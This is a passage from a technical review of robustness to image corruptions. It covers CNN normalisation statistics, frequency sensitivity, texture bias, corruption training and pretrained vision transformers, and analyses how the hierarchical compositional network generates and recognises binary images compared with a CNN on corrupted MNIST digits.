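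The method needs test images that share a corruption. When Schneider and colleagues mixed corruption types and severities, the error fell only from 61.1% to 60.9%. Images from a hospital scanner with a constant fault might meet this condition, but unrelated photographs sent to a service by many users would not.

In Schneider and colleagues' experiments, re-estimating the network's means and variances from all 50,000 images raised accuracy on corrupted images from 39.2% to 50.7%. This recovered 11.5 of the 36.9 points lost to corruption, or under a third. They argue that shifts in these statistics explain most of the loss, but this result supports a weaker claim. Some of the remaining loss is probably unrecoverable, since the highest severities nearly destroy the picture. The improvement still shows that useful features survive in many images that the network mislabels.

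Networks without batch normalisation also do badly on corrupted images, so it is not the root of the problem. ResNet-50s with group normalisation, which does not depend on batch statistics, and with Fixup, which trains networks without normalisation layers, had mCEs of 72.4% and 72.0% respectively. They did somewhat better than the ordinary network and much worse than the one with recomputed statistics. Corruption presumably shifts their intermediate values too, but they have no saved statistics that an engineer could easily replace.

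### Sensitivity to spatial frequency

Spatial frequency describes how quickly brightness varies across an image. A clear sky has mostly low frequencies, and a fine checkerboard has mostly high ones. Yin and colleagues tested CNNs by adding faint wave patterns of the same total strength, one frequency at a time, and recording the error. On both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, networks trained without added noise were highly sensitive to all but the lowest frequencies.

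Another of their experiments suggests why. They trained and tested networks on ImageNet photographs after removing most of the frequencies. Accuracy was still above 30% when only low frequencies were left and the pictures looked like blobs of colour, and about 50% when only high frequencies were left and people could see almost nothing. Fine detail evidently predicts the label well, so training tends to produce networks that use it. Natural images have relatively little energy at high frequencies, whereas Gaussian noise spreads its energy evenly, so the noise obscures fine detail first.

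If this explanation is right, making a network rely less on fine detail should help against noise. Yin and colleagues did this either by adding Gaussian noise to the training images or by placing a filter in front of the network to remove high frequencies. The table gives accuracy on CIFAR-10 and its corrupted version, averaged over five severities.

| Test images | Ordinary training (%) | Noise in training (%) | High frequencies removed (%) |
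| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Clean | 96.3 | 93.7 | 92.4 |
| Shot noise | 67.7 | 92.3 | 74.5 |
| Impulse noise | 54.3 | 83.1 | 60.0 |
| Glass blur | 56.8 | 80.5 | 87.7 |
| Fog | 90.0 | 71.9 | 81.9 |
| Contrast | 82.3 | 57.0 | 69.2 |

Both changes improved recognition of images corrupted by noise and glass blur, but worsened it for images with fog or altered contrast. Fog and altered contrast mainly affect low frequencies, which these networks had come to rely on more.

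The explanation works less well for low-frequency corruptions such as fog. Yin and colleagues added random noise to the training images, with the same average strength as fog at every frequency. Accuracy on the heaviest fog fell from 74.3% to 46.3%, when it should have risen if frequency were all that mattered. They suspect that a network can learn to ignore high frequencies much more easily than low ones, because most of the content of a natural image is at low frequencies. Fog's spatial structure may also matter, since the noise did not reproduce it.

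### Texture or local shape

Geirhos and colleagues proposed the texture hypothesis in 2019, which holds that CNNs trained on ImageNet recognise objects largely by texture, such as fur, and give less weight to overall shape. They tested networks on images in which shape and texture indicate different classes, and checked which of the two matched the network's answer. Since noise, weather and compression all disturb texture, a network that depends on it should do badly on corrupted photographs.

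One remedy is to train on stylised images, which are photographs repainted in the style of other pictures so that texture no longer indicates the class. Hendrycks and Dietterich report that a ResNet-50 trained on both ordinary and stylised photographs has a mean corruption error (mCE) of 69.3%, down from 76.7% with ordinary photographs alone. Its accuracy on clean photographs is slightly lower, at 74.6% compared with 76.1%, according to Rusak and colleagues.

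That improvement is weaker evidence for the hypothesis than it appears, because repainting an image changes more than its texture. Rusak and colleagues obtained a similar gain by adding Gaussian noise to the training images. On ImageNet-C without its three noise types, their network scored 47.1%, the network trained on stylised images 46.6%, and the ordinary ResNet-50 42.3%. Adding noise may also discourage reliance on texture, though that was not its purpose.

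In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) dispute the original diagnosis of texture bias. A forced choice between conflicting cues shows which cue determines the network's answer, but not how much the network relies on each one. They therefore suppressed shape, texture and colour separately and measured how much recognition worsened. CNNs depended mainly on local shape, and newer architectures and training methods reduced this dependence considerably.

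Local shape might include the curve of an ear but not the ear's position in the animal's outline. Blur and noise damage small contours as well as texture, so this finding is compatible with the frequency explanation. However, it is a reason not to treat "texture bias" as an established cause of corruption errors.

### How far training on corruptions carries over

Preparing a network for corruptions missing from its training images is much harder than training it on the ones it will be tested on. In Mu and Gilmer's held-out experiment, training on 30 of 31 corruptions raised average accuracy on the missing one by only 1.3 percentage points. The individual results for the 15 corruptions in MNIST-C suggest that even this small gain is unreliable.

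| Corruption tested | Clean training (%) | Trained on the other 30 (%) | Trained on all 31 (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Shifted digit | 56.33 | 87.39 | 96.88 |
| Canny edges | 67.17 | 73.98 | 95.72 |
| Fog | 91.68 | 96.57 | 96.38 |
| Zigzag | 91.79 | 96.13 | 97.92 |
| Glass blur | 94.01 | 96.14 | 96.64 |
| Motion blur | 93.67 | 94.71 | 97.56 |
| Dotted line | 98.09 | 98.81 | 98.82 |
| Rotation | 93.73 | 94.33 | 97.39 |
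| Impulse noise | 95.20 | 95.79 | 97.56 |
| Spatter | 97.76 | 97.74 | 98.10 |
| Shot noise | 98.26 | 98.06 | 97.86 |
| Shear | 97.68 | 96.87 | 98.16 |
| Brightness | 97.32 | 94.99 | 97.75 |
| Scale | 96.01 | 85.40 | 97.54 |
| Stripe | 91.47 | 75.36 | 98.21 |

Accuracy on shifted digits rose by 31 points, which accounts for about one point of the 1.3-point average gain over all 31 corruptions. Across the other 14 corruptions in the table, accuracy fell by 0.6 points on average. The stripe result is especially odd because the training set included fully inverted digits. Perhaps the network learned to handle inversion only when it covers the whole image, and so has trouble with partly inverted digits. Mu and Gilmer did not test this.

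Yin and colleagues ran a similar experiment on CIFAR-10 and got a very different result. Over the 13 corruptions they could test, average accuracy on the corruption left out of training rose from 76.4% to 91.9%. But their suite contains several kinds of noise and several kinds of blur, so the training set usually still included a corruption similar to the missing one. Accuracy on impulse noise rose from 54.3% to 90.2%, while accuracy on fog rose only from 90.0% to 90.6%. Mu and Gilmer's 31 corruptions also included similar ones, but a network that already labels 98% of digits with shot noise correctly can improve little by training on speckle noise.

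Laugros and colleagues tested whether training on one corruption helps with similar ones, using a ResNet-18 and photographs from five broad ImageNet classes. An ordinary network kept 79% of its clean accuracy under salt-and-pepper noise, while one trained on speckle noise kept 96%. Training on defocus blur raised the share kept under glass blur from 74% to 98%. They then reduced their list to ten dissimilar corruptions, with one noise and one blur, and again tested networks on corruptions left out of training. The gains were slight; with Gaussian noise left out, for example, the share kept rose from 81% to 83%. These results agree with Mintun and colleagues' finding that the training alteration most similar to the test corruption matters most.

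Rusak and colleagues' noise training is the best evidence that training on one corruption can help with others. They fine-tuned a trained ResNet-50 with Gaussian noise added to half the images in each batch. The strength of the noise mattered a great deal, and the best standard deviation was about 0.5 on a scale where pixels run from 0 to 1. Accuracy on ImageNet-C rose from 39.2% to 49.4%, with a loss of only 0.2 points on clean photographs. Part of that gain came from noise corruptions in the test set, which resemble the training noise. With those excluded from the test, accuracy rose from 42.3% to 47.1%.

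The details of noise training seem to matter. Yin and colleagues trained on ImageNet with noise added to every image, at a strength drawn at random between 0 and 0.4. Their published scores for nine corruptions other than noise average 53.5% with ordinary training and 53.7% with noise training. The two teams tested somewhat different sets of corruptions, but that seems unlikely to explain all of the difference in their results. Rusak and colleagues also found that a single well-chosen noise strength worked better than a mixture of strengths on corruptions other than noise.

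They improved accuracy slightly by training a second network to generate the most harmful noise possible while the classifier learned to resist it. Combining a version of this method with stylised images gave 52.6% accuracy on ImageNet-C, or 50.6% with the noise corruptions excluded, but clean accuracy fell to 74.1%. Even this network is therefore more than 20 points less accurate on corrupted images than on clean ones. Their best noise-trained digit network scored 92.4% on MNIST-C, only about a point above Mu and Gilmer's published figure for a plain CNN, although the two teams used different networks.

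### Large pretrained models

The best recent scores on ImageNet-C are far better than these and come from vision transformers, which divide an image into patches and pass information between all of them. *DINOv3* (2025), which introduced a large model of the same name, compares nine such models. Each stays frozen after pretraining on a large image collection, and only a linear classifier on top learns from clean ImageNet images.

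| Model | Pretraining material | Clean accuracy (%) | ImageNet-C score (lower is better) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DINOv3 | images alone | 88.4 | 19.6 |
| PEcore | images with text | 89.3 | 22.7 |
| DINOv2 | images alone | 87.3 | 24.1 |
| AM-RADIOv2.5 | outputs of other vision models | 88.0 | 27.1 |
| AIMv2 | images with text | 87.9 | 29.5 |
| SigLIP 2 | images with text | 89.1 | 30.0 |
| Web-DINO | images alone | 85.9 | 31.2 |
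| EVA-CLIP | images with text | 87.9 | 33.0 |
| Franca | images alone | 84.8 | 40.0 |

The scores are probably mean corruption errors, in which case DINOv3 scores 19.6 and ResNet-50 scores 76.7. If they are plain error rates, the ResNet-50 figure to compare is 60.8. Either way, errors have fallen by a factor of three to four since ResNet-50.

Clean accuracy also predicts robustness less reliably than it did among the older CNNs. SigLIP 2 is slightly more accurate than DINOv3 on clean photographs, but its ImageNet-C score is ten points worse. Learning to generate images in pretraining does not guarantee an advantage either. AIMv2 learned to predict both pixels and text, and it ranks in the middle.

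Noise remains a weakness for at least some web-trained models. *SwordBench* (2026) tested CLIP, a model that learned to match images with captions, and found that its accuracy dropped visibly starting at severity 3 for Gaussian noise and severity 4 for shot noise. *SwordBench* left out severity 5 because corruption at that level often hides the object.

Some of the progress may come from pretraining on images with similar damage, since Li and colleagues easily found such images in a large web collection. Schneider and colleagues provide indirect evidence of how much by comparing two ResNeXt-101 networks, one trained on ImageNet alone and one pretrained on 3.5 billion Instagram images.

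| Training | mCE with saved statistics (%) | mCE with recomputed statistics (%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ImageNet alone | 66.6 | 56.7 |
| Instagram, then ImageNet | 51.7 | 51.6 |

Pretraining on Instagram gave an advantage of 14.9 points, which shrank to 5.1 when both networks used statistics recomputed on the corrupted images at test time. About two-thirds of the benefit therefore overlaps with what the ImageNet-trained network gains from recomputing them. The Instagram photographs may already have included plenty of noise, blur and compression. The extra data could also have produced features that are more stable in general, even under corruptions it didn't contain.

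Exposure to web images probably does not fully explain the best scores, since EVA-CLIP, with 18 billion parameters, scores 13 points worse than DINOv3. The models also differ in size, training method and choice of data, and the table does not show how much each difference matters. A direct test would be to remove damaged photographs from a pretraining collection and train the same model again. Neither Schneider and colleagues nor *DINOv3* reports such an experiment, so it is unknown how much of the gain comes from having seen similar damage in pretraining.

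## How the hierarchical compositional network generates and recognises an image

The networks in the previous section compute a label from an image. For the HCN, Lázaro-Gredilla and colleagues instead began by defining a random procedure that generates a binary image from a class, and then derived a method for working backwards from the image to the class. That method has the same form as a convolutional network. If the HCN recognises corrupted digits better than a CNN, the reason is probably the weights it learns, since the two do much the same computation at test time.

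### From a class to an image

The HCN first picks a class, with equal probability for each. It then picks one of that class's templates, each representing one way the class can look. A furniture class, for example, might have one template for a chair and another for a table. The MNIST model has 32 templates for each digit.

A template lists parts and their positions. A part is a small binary pattern, such as a piece of a stroke, and all the templates share one stock of parts (64 in the MNIST model). Before drawing a part, the HCN shifts it randomly within a small pooling window. A 3×3 window allows a shift of up to one pixel in each direction. Pooling here produces the small displacements that pooling in a CNN discards. The HCN combines overlapping parts by OR, so a pixel is on if at least one part has ink there. Finally, the noisy channel turns each off pixel on with probability p10 and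 each on pixel off with probability p01, both below one half.

A single row of nine pixels is enough to show these steps. Suppose there is one part, with the pattern 1 0 1 1, and the template places copies of it at positions 2 and 4. The pooling window covers three positions. The first copy happens to stay at 2, and the second moves to 5.

| Step | Row of pixels |
| --- | --- |
| First copy, at position 2 | 0 1 0 1 1 0 0 0 0 |
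| Second copy, moved to position 5 | 0 0 0 0 1 0 1 1 0 |
| Sum of the two | 0 1 0 1 2 0 1 1 0 |
| After OR | 0 1 0 1 1 0 1 1 0 |
| After noise | 0 1 0 1 1 0 1 1 1 |

If both flip probabilities are 0.1, the channel turns the clean row into this noisy one with probability 0.9⁸ × 0.1, or about 0.043. Each copy also had a one-in-three chance of landing where it did, so the template produces the row in this way with probability about 0.005.

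Placing the copies and combining them by OR is called binary convolution:

R = min(1, Σ_f S_f ∗ W_f)

Here W_f is the pattern of part f, S_f is a grid with a 1 wherever that part goes, and ∗ is ordinary convolution. The minimum turns the 2 in the table into a 1. The two-layer MNIST model applies binary convolution and pooling twice. A template is a binary pattern made of parts instead of pixels, and a second pooling step lets each part's pixels move slightly too.

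Lázaro-Gredilla and colleagues use three kinds of factor to express everything in the procedure except the priors and the noisy channel. A factor is a rule that assigns a log-probability to each combination of values of a few binary variables, where 0 means the combination is certain and −∞ means it is impossible.

- AND(b | t₁, t₂) is 0 if b equals "t₁ and t₂", and −∞ otherwise. A part puts ink on a pixel if the part is in the right place and its pattern has ink at that point.
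- OR(b | t₁, …, t_M) is 0 if b is on exactly when at least one of the t's is on, and −∞ otherwise.
- POOL(b₁, …, b_M | t) is −log M if t is on and exactly one of the b's is on. It is 0 if t and all the b's are off, and −∞ otherwise. The b's are the M places to which t can move.

POOL also handles the choice of class and template, since each means picking exactly one option from a list.

### Learning the parts

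During training, the HCN gets images, and labels if there are any. It has to find the patterns of the parts, their positions in each image and the shifts. With a single layer, the aim is to find the S and W that maximise

log p(X | S, W) + log p(S) + log p(W)

where X stands for the training images. The last term is a sparse prior, which makes each weight in W unlikely to be on. In the MNIST model, the prior probability is 0.001 for a weight in a part and 0.05 for one in a template. Turning on a weight in a part therefore lowers the total by log(0.999/0.001), or about 6.9, and is worthwhile only if it makes the training images more probable by at least that much.

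The HCN treats its weights as binary latent variables and infers them together with the positions, whereas most methods treat weights as parameters and adjust them separately from the latent variables.

This search problem is hard even in the simple case where every grid has a height and width of one. It then becomes Boolean matrix factorisation, the task of writing a table of 0s and 1s as a combination of two smaller tables, which is NP-hard. Ravanbakhsh, Póczos and Greiner (2015), in *Boolean Matrix Factorization and Noisy Completion via Message Passing*, showed that message passing still finds good approximate solutions, and Lázaro-Gredilla and colleagues extended the idea to images.

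In max-product message passing, each factor sends each of its variables a message, a single number that estimates how much higher the best attainable total would be with that variable on than off. The sum of a variable's incoming messages is its belief, and a positive belief favours "on". The method gives the exact optimum if the graph of factors and variables is a tree. The HCN's graph has many loops, so the result is approximate, and the messages may never converge.

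Training alternates between two passes:

1. The forward pass starts at the image and works up. At each layer, it updates the messages about the shifts, then those about the unshifted positions, and then those about the weights and the positions of the parts. This last group goes through the AND and OR factors in random order. At the top, the label fixes the class if it is known.
2. The backward pass starts at the class and works down, updating the messages that tell each layer which parts to expect and where. It does not update the messages to the weights.

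The forward pass can average each new pooling message with its previous value to help the messages converge. After enough rounds, weights with a positive belief become 1 and the others become 0.

Storing all the messages for 400 MNIST digits took up to about 150 gigabytes of memory, and training took around 17 hours on one processor. Lázaro-Gredilla and colleagues also describe an online version that processes small batches and discards most of the messages afterwards. They demonstrated it on small images of scattered letters, and say that larger training sets would need it.

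The learning method works well on artificial images. One test used pictures made of repeated shapes and measured the bits needed to transmit the parts, their positions and any remaining errors, as a percentage of the bits needed for the raw picture. For an image of symbols, the HCN needed 11% and an earlier method, noisy-OR component analysis, needed 85%. For an image of text, the figures were 28% and 84%. The two methods were nearly equal on a simple image of two bars.

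In another test, each image combined a square or a circle with one of two diagonal lines. After training on 100 unlabelled images, the HCN had a template for each of the four combinations and assigned all but 60 of 10,000 test images to the right one. However, a procedure equivalent to a two-layer HCN generated the images, so they fit the model's assumptions exactly. Real handwriting may not, because it need not consist of reusable binary parts.

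*Graphical Models with Attention for Context-Specific Independence* (2021) uses the single-layer HCN on its own, without pooling, to learn the parts of objects from binary images.

### Why learning needs explaining away

The OR factor makes rival parts compete to account for the same ink. Suppose a pixel is on, both flip probabilities are 1%, and two parts could have put ink there. Treating the pixel as ink from a part is then better than treating it as noise by log(0.99/0.01), or about 4.6. The message that the OR factor sends to the first part depends on the evidence for the second:

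- If the second part is definitely absent, the first gets the full 4.6.
- If the evidence for the second part is −2, the first gets only 2. Without the first part, the best explanation is that the second is present after all, which gives 4.6 − 2 = 2.6. With the first part, the total is 4.6.
- If the evidence for the second part is +3, the first gets 0. The second part is already present and accounts for the pixel, so adding the first gains nothing.

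Explaining away gives a part credit mainly for ink that the other parts do not account for. If every part instead received credit for all the ink it could cover, several parts could learn the same stroke, or one part could learn a whole digit that smaller parts already describe. The sparse prior then removes weights with too little credit, and the two together favour a small number of distinct parts.

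In *Learning noisy-OR Bayesian Networks with Max-Product Belief Propagation*, Dedieu, Zhou and colleagues (2023) contrast this with a recognition network, which estimates all the latent variables in one pass. They argue that such a network cannot explain away competing causes, so it selects every cause consistent with the image. On seven synthetic datasets, each built from eight hidden patterns, they compared max-product training with published results for a recognition network. With 16 or 32 latent variables, max-product recovered at least seven of the eight patterns on average and always did better than the recognition network.

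Dedieu and colleagues' other main comparison has a more dramatic result but is weaker evidence about explaining away. They generated 100 binary images by placing four small patterns at various positions, much as a single-layer HCN does. On a scale from 0 to 1, the overlap between the learned and true patterns was 0.99 for max-product training and 0.00 for a variational method. The variational method can also explain away, and they attribute its failure to poor local optima, so the result is evidence for max-product as a search method.

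They also tested inferring patterns and positions jointly, which is closer to how the HCN learns, and the overlap was 0.94. Lázaro-Gredilla, Dedieu and George (2021), in *Perturb-and-max-product*, had applied that approach to the same problem, which has 40,680 binary variables.

### Recognition as a convolutional network

To classify a new image, the HCN keeps its weights fixed and makes one forward pass. Lázaro-Gredilla and colleagues found that further passes were unnecessary. The messages from above start at −∞, so the HCN computes the evidence for each part as if all the others were absent. This is the first of the three cases above, in which a pixel fully supports every part that covers it. The HCN therefore uses explaining away to learn its parts but not to classify images.

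The support from one pixel follows from the noisy channel. Suppose a template has ink at a certain pixel. If that pixel is on in the image, its probability is 1 − p01 under the template and p10 on a blank background. If it is off, the probabilities are p01 and 1 − p10. The logarithms of the two ratios are

k1 = log((1 − p01) / p10)

k0 = log(p01 / (1 − p10))

With both flip probabilities below one half, k1 is positive and k0 is negative. For a template with n pixels of ink, of which h are on in the image, the total is

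score = k1·h + k0·(n − h)

This is the log of the ratio between the image's probability under the template and its probability under a blank page. Pixels outside the template have the same probability in both cases, so they cancel. *Parameters of Codes for the Binary Asymmetric Channel* (Cotardo and Ravagnani, 2020) derives an equivalent formula for the probability that noise turns one string of bits into another. That formula counts the ink a template leaves uncovered, while the one above counts the ink it covers. The two counts add up to all the ink in the image, so both formulas rank the templates in the same order.

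Once training has fixed the weights, summing the evidence for a part at every position is an ordinary convolution. The POOL factor then takes the largest of its M inputs, as in max-pooling, and subtracts the constant log M.

The nine-pixel row shows the computation in reverse. In the noisy version, 0 1 0 1 1 0 1 1 1, each on pixel counts as +1 and each off pixel as −1. The part 1 0 1 1 fits at six positions, where it scores −1, 3, −1, 1, 3 and 1. The template has copies of the part at positions 2 and 4, and pooling takes the highest score within one step of each. Both of these scores are 3, at positions 2 and 5, so the template scores 6 and the second copy is shifted by one step. The noisy ninth pixel raised the score only at position 6, which is outside both windows.

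The forward pass is approximate because it uses ordinary convolution, whereas binary convolution would count a pixel shared by overlapping parts only once. In the example, the two copies overlap at the fifth pixel, so the forward pass counts that pixel twice and gives the template a score of 6, although only five pixels of ink support it. Templates with overlapping parts can therefore get too much credit for ink and too large a penalty for missing ink.

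Lázaro-Gredilla and colleagues conclude that copying the HCN's weights into a CNN with linear activations gives the same classifications. The CNN's input has to be (k1 − k0)·X + k0, because with raw 0s and 1s a template's score would rise for ink that is present but not fall for ink that is missing. On a clean image of an F, the template for an E would then score as high as the template for an F. A standard max-pooling layer also does not subtract the constant log M, so the match is exact if these constants add up to the same amount for every template. Otherwise, the CNN needs a separate bias for each template.

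Other generative models lead to similar networks. Patel, Nguyen and Baraniuk (2016), in *A Probabilistic Framework for Deep Learning*, started from templates with Gaussian noise and derived convolution, max-pooling and the ReLU, a common activation that replaces negative values with 0. In their model, the ReLU comes from a switch that decides whether to draw a template at all. For a template μ, an image I and noise variance σ², the score is

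⟨μ, I⟩/σ² − ‖μ‖²/(2σ²)

plus a constant from the switch. If μ and I are binary, this equals (h − n/2)/σ², so it penalises large templates in the same way as the HCN with symmetric noise. Patel and colleagues obtain an ordinary CNN by letting training choose the weights and biases freely, without the restrictions of the generative model. Two networks can therefore have the same form and still learn very different weights.

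*U-Nets as Belief Propagation* (Mei, 2025) proves a more general result for tree-structured generative models. A convolutional network can approximate the best possible classifier for such a model, and the number of training examples it needs grows only polynomially with image size. Mei's layers differ from standard convolutions because they apply small neural networks at each position. The theorem does not cover the HCN, because parts in a tree never overlap and so never compete for the same pixel.

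### Whether the noise level affects the chosen class

Lázaro-Gredilla and colleagues claim that p01 and p10 do not affect the class chosen by a single forward pass. They reason that changing these values applies the same increasing function to all the messages at a given layer, so the largest message remains the largest.

The argument holds for max-pooling but not for sums over different numbers of pixels. Rearranging the score gives

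score = (k1 − k0)·h + k0·n

The second term depends on the template's size, and its weight relative to the first changes with the noise. For example, suppose template A has 10 pixels, 8 of which are on in the image, and template B has 6 pixels, 5 of which are on. The table gives their scores without the pooling constants.

| p01 (ink disappears) | p10 (ink appears) | k1 | k0 | Score of A | Score of B |
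| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 2.20 | −2.20 | 13.18 | 8.79 |
| 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.85 | −0.85 | 5.08 | 3.39 |
| 0.3 | 0.01 | 4.25 | −1.19 | 31.60 | 20.05 |
| 0.01 | 0.3 | 1.19 | −4.25 | 1.05 | 1.72 |

If the noise is symmetric, k0 = −k1 and the score is k1·(2h − n). A scores 6·k1 and B scores 4·k1, so A wins at every flip rate below one half. B wins in the last row. Ink rarely disappears there, so A's second missing pixel lowers its score a lot. A's three extra matches raise its score only a little because stray ink is common. B is about twice as probable as A given that noise, so choosing A would be a mistake.

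A has three more matches than B and one more missing pixel, so it wins only if a missing pixel subtracts less than three times what a match adds. In the last row, the ratio of these two amounts is 3.56, so A loses. Qureshi, Costa and colleagues studied the same ratio for recovering a transmitted string of bits in *On Equivalence of Binary Asymmetric Channels regarding the Maximum Likelihood Decoding* (2016). They found that all symmetric channels lead to the same decisions but that asymmetric ones in general do not. The longer the string, the more precisely one has to know the flip probabilities to be sure of the same decisions, and an image with hundreds of pixels is a long string.

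Cotardo and Ravagnani give an even smaller example. Suppose the true pattern is 000, 010, 110 or 111, and the image shows 001. The closest pattern is 000, which differs in one pixel. But if ink disappears with probability 0.4 and appears with probability 0.1, the most probable pattern is 111, which differs in two.

Without the pooling constants, the claim is exact when the noise is symmetric, as above, or when all the templates have the same number of pixels. In the second case, k0·n is the same for every template, so the one with the most matches wins. Digit templates are unlikely to be the same size, since a 1 usually has less ink than an 8.

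The claim can fail even for symmetric noise, because the pooling constants stay the same as k1 changes. If each pixel has its own 3×3 window, it subtracts log 9, or about 2.2, from the score. A has four more pixels than B, so with equal numbers of parts, the constants subtract 8.8 more from A's score. A's lead of 2·k1 exceeds this difference only if the flip rate is below 1/82, or about 1.2%. At higher rates, B scores higher, but a CNN that has the copied weights without the constants would still choose A.

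The MNIST experiments also depart from the theory. Lázaro-Gredilla and colleagues first passed each digit through 16 filters that respond to strokes in different directions, then gave the HCN the 16 resulting channels. The HCN's noisy channel flips each value in them independently. But flipping one pixel of the original digit can change several nearby values in several channels, so even simple pixel noise does not match the model's assumption of independence.

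### What noise, clutter and deletion do to the scores

Even where the claim is exact, it concerns only how the HCN ranks templates for a given image. Accuracy can still change as images get noisier, because noise also changes h, the number of matching pixels. Suppose A is the right template and B and C are wrong ones, where C has 16 pixels, 9 of them on. If we assume symmetric noise and leave out the pooling constants, each score is k1 × (matching pixels − missing pixels). The table gives the difference in parentheses.

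| Damage to the image | A (right) | B (wrong) | C (wrong) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 6 | 4 | 2 |
| One pixel in ten flipped (average) | 4.8 | 3.2 | 1.6 |
| Line through three of C's missing pixels | 6 | 4 | 8 |
| Half of the ink deleted (average) | −2 | −1 | −7 |

Noise that flips pixels at random reduces all the average scores by the same proportion, here 20%, so the right template stays ahead on average, though it can still lose on any one image. A's average lead over B is 1.6, with a standard deviation of 2.4 if the two templates share no pixels. With ten times as many pixels in each template, the lead would be 16 and the standard deviation 7.6. Large templates therefore tolerate independent noise much better than small ones. These figures leave out max-pooling, which picks the best of several noisy positions and so raises the scores of wrong templates too.

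Clutter cannot lower any template's score, because extra ink has no effect outside a template and adds a match inside it. It causes errors by raising the scores of wrong templates, which usually have more unmatched pixels that the ink can fill. For example, if a line added to an image of an A happens to run along a stroke of the C template, C can win even though A fits as well as before.

Deleting ink cannot raise any template's score, and it tends to lower the correct template's score the most because that template had the most matches. If ink disappears evenly, template A scores higher than template B until a third of the ink is gone. After that, B scores higher because it has fewer pixels that can be missing.

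Adjusting the flip probabilities to the damage can help. With p01 = 0.3 and p10 = 0.01, a missing pixel lowers the score only slightly, and A stays ahead of B until about 71% of the ink is missing. For the line, A beats both rivals only if the penalty for a missing pixel is between two and three times what a match adds. C wins below that range and B wins above it. Like recomputing normalisation statistics in a CNN, this adjustment uses information about the corruption but changes no learned weights. It is useful only because the noise-invariance claim does not hold in general.

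More passes through the HCN would not fully solve the problem of clutter. The model draws exactly one template per image, so a foreign line has to be part of that template or noise. Explaining away can determine which of the digit's parts produced a pixel, but the model has no separate object to account for the line. Lázaro-Gredilla and colleagues point out that one could change the class layer after training, without relearning the parts, to allow combinations of classes in one image. A second template could then account for some of the extra ink, provided the HCN had learned one that looked enough like a line.

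## Generative and discriminative training compared on corrupted digits

The HCN and a CNN do much the same computation on a test image, so comparing them is largely a way to compare how they learned their weights. Lázaro-Gredilla and colleagues compared the two on MNIST in 2016. The HCN made more errors than the CNN on clean digits but fewer on all six kinds of corrupted digits.

### The MNIST experiment

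Both models learned from the first 40 examples of each digit, 400 in all, because the aim was to generalise from very few examples. The same fixed filters for stroke direction converted each digit into 16 channels for both models. The HCN had two layers, each with 3×3 pooling, and Lázaro-Gredilla and colleagues set its sparse priors in advance without tuning them.

The CNN had to match the HCN's number of layers and pooling sizes. Within those limits, the researchers tried various architectures, activations and forms of regularisation, and kept the network with the lowest error on the clean test digits. This network had 96 features in its first layer, compared with the HCN's 64. The researchers then tested both models on corrupted digits without retraining. The table gives each model's error rates and the increase over its clean error in percentage points.

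| Corruption | HCN error (%) | CNN error (%) | HCN increase | CNN increase |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 11.15 | 9.53 | | |
| Noise | 20.69 | 39.28 | 9.54 | 29.75 |
| Border | 16.97 | 17.78 | 5.82 | 8.25 |
| Patches | 14.52 | 16.27 | 3.37 | 6.74 |
| Grid | 68.52 | 82.69 | 57.37 | 73.16 |
| Line clutter | 37.22 | 55.77 | 26.07 | 46.24 |
| Deletion | 22.03 | 25.05 | 10.88 | 15.52 |
| Mean of the six | 30.0 | 39.5 | 18.8 | 29.9 |

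The HCN's average error on corrupted digits is 9.5 points lower than the CNN's, but its error on clean digits is 1.6 points higher. If the six corruptions were equally common, the HCN would make fewer errors overall once corrupted digits made up more than about 15% of the total.

Noise, line clutter and the grid account for 90% of the HCN's advantage. On the other three corruptions, the HCN's average error rate is 17.8% and the CNN's is 19.7%. The HCN leads by 14 points on the grid, but it still labels only 31% of those digits correctly. The CNN labels 17% correctly, and random guessing would get about 10%.

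With the CNN as the baseline, the HCN's mean corruption error is 79% and its relative mean corruption error is 60%. The relative score makes the HCN look even better partly because the HCN has a higher clean error than the CNN.

The 0.81-point gap on borders is too small to mean much. If the test used 10,000 digits and the two models' mistakes were independent, that gap is about 1.5 standard errors, compared with 3.8 for clean digits and 3.4 for patches. These figures account only for the choice of test digits. A different set of 400 training digits could also change the results, and Lázaro-Gredilla and colleagues report a single set of error rates, with no measure of their variation. That variation could plausibly reverse a gap of one or two points, but probably not the gaps of 14 to 19 points on noise, line clutter and the grid.

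The CNN was chosen by its error on the clean test set, so its 9.53% error there is slightly optimistic, and the HCN's true disadvantage on clean digits may be smaller than it appears. Choosing by clean error could also have excluded a more robust CNN. For example, Rusak and colleagues' noise-trained ResNet-50 lost 0.2 points of accuracy on clean photographs but gained about ten on corrupted ones, so selection on clean accuracy alone would have excluded it.

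### What the comparison isolates

The HCN classifies in a single forward pass without explaining away, so explaining away at test time can't be the cause of its lead. The learned weights must therefore account for most of the difference. But the two sets of weights differ in more than the training objective. The HCN's weights are binary, a sparse prior keeps most of them off, and they are learned by message passing instead of gradient descent. The CNN could also use other activations and more features, so some of the gap may come from its architecture.

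A second experiment by Lázaro-Gredilla and colleagues separates architecture from training, though only on the artificial images that combine a square or a circle with one of two diagonal lines. They grouped the four combinations into two classes so that neither the shape nor the line was enough to determine the class. They moved the shapes, lines and individual pixels slightly at random, and flipped one pixel in a thousand. Three models learned from 100 labelled images and classified 10,000 new ones:

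| Model | Training | Test error (%) | Errors in 10,000 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| HCN | generative | 0.07 | 7 |
| CNN with the HCN's functional form | discriminative | 0.5 | 50 |
| Standard CNN with ReLUs and a fully connected layer | discriminative | 2.5 | 250 |

The first two models have the same functional form, so the sevenfold difference between them comes from how they were trained. Architecture had an effect of similar size, since it accounts for the fivefold difference between the two CNNs. This is a reason not to credit the whole MNIST gap to generative learning.

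Some choices favoured the CNNs. Lázaro-Gredilla and colleagues picked the CNNs' regularisation strength by test-set performance, and restarted their training many times from random weights to get good results. But the choice of images favoured the HCN much more. The researchers generated the images with a process equivalent to a two-layer HCN, then gave the HCN the matching architecture, noise settings and sparsity settings. The HCN had to recover only the parts and templates, whereas the CNNs had to find a rule without information about how the images were generated.

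This experiment also doesn't test corruption, because the training and test images have the same low level of noise. A further comparison varied the noise, but the paper describes this as changing the training set, so it doesn't clearly show how a model trained on clean images performs on noisy ones.

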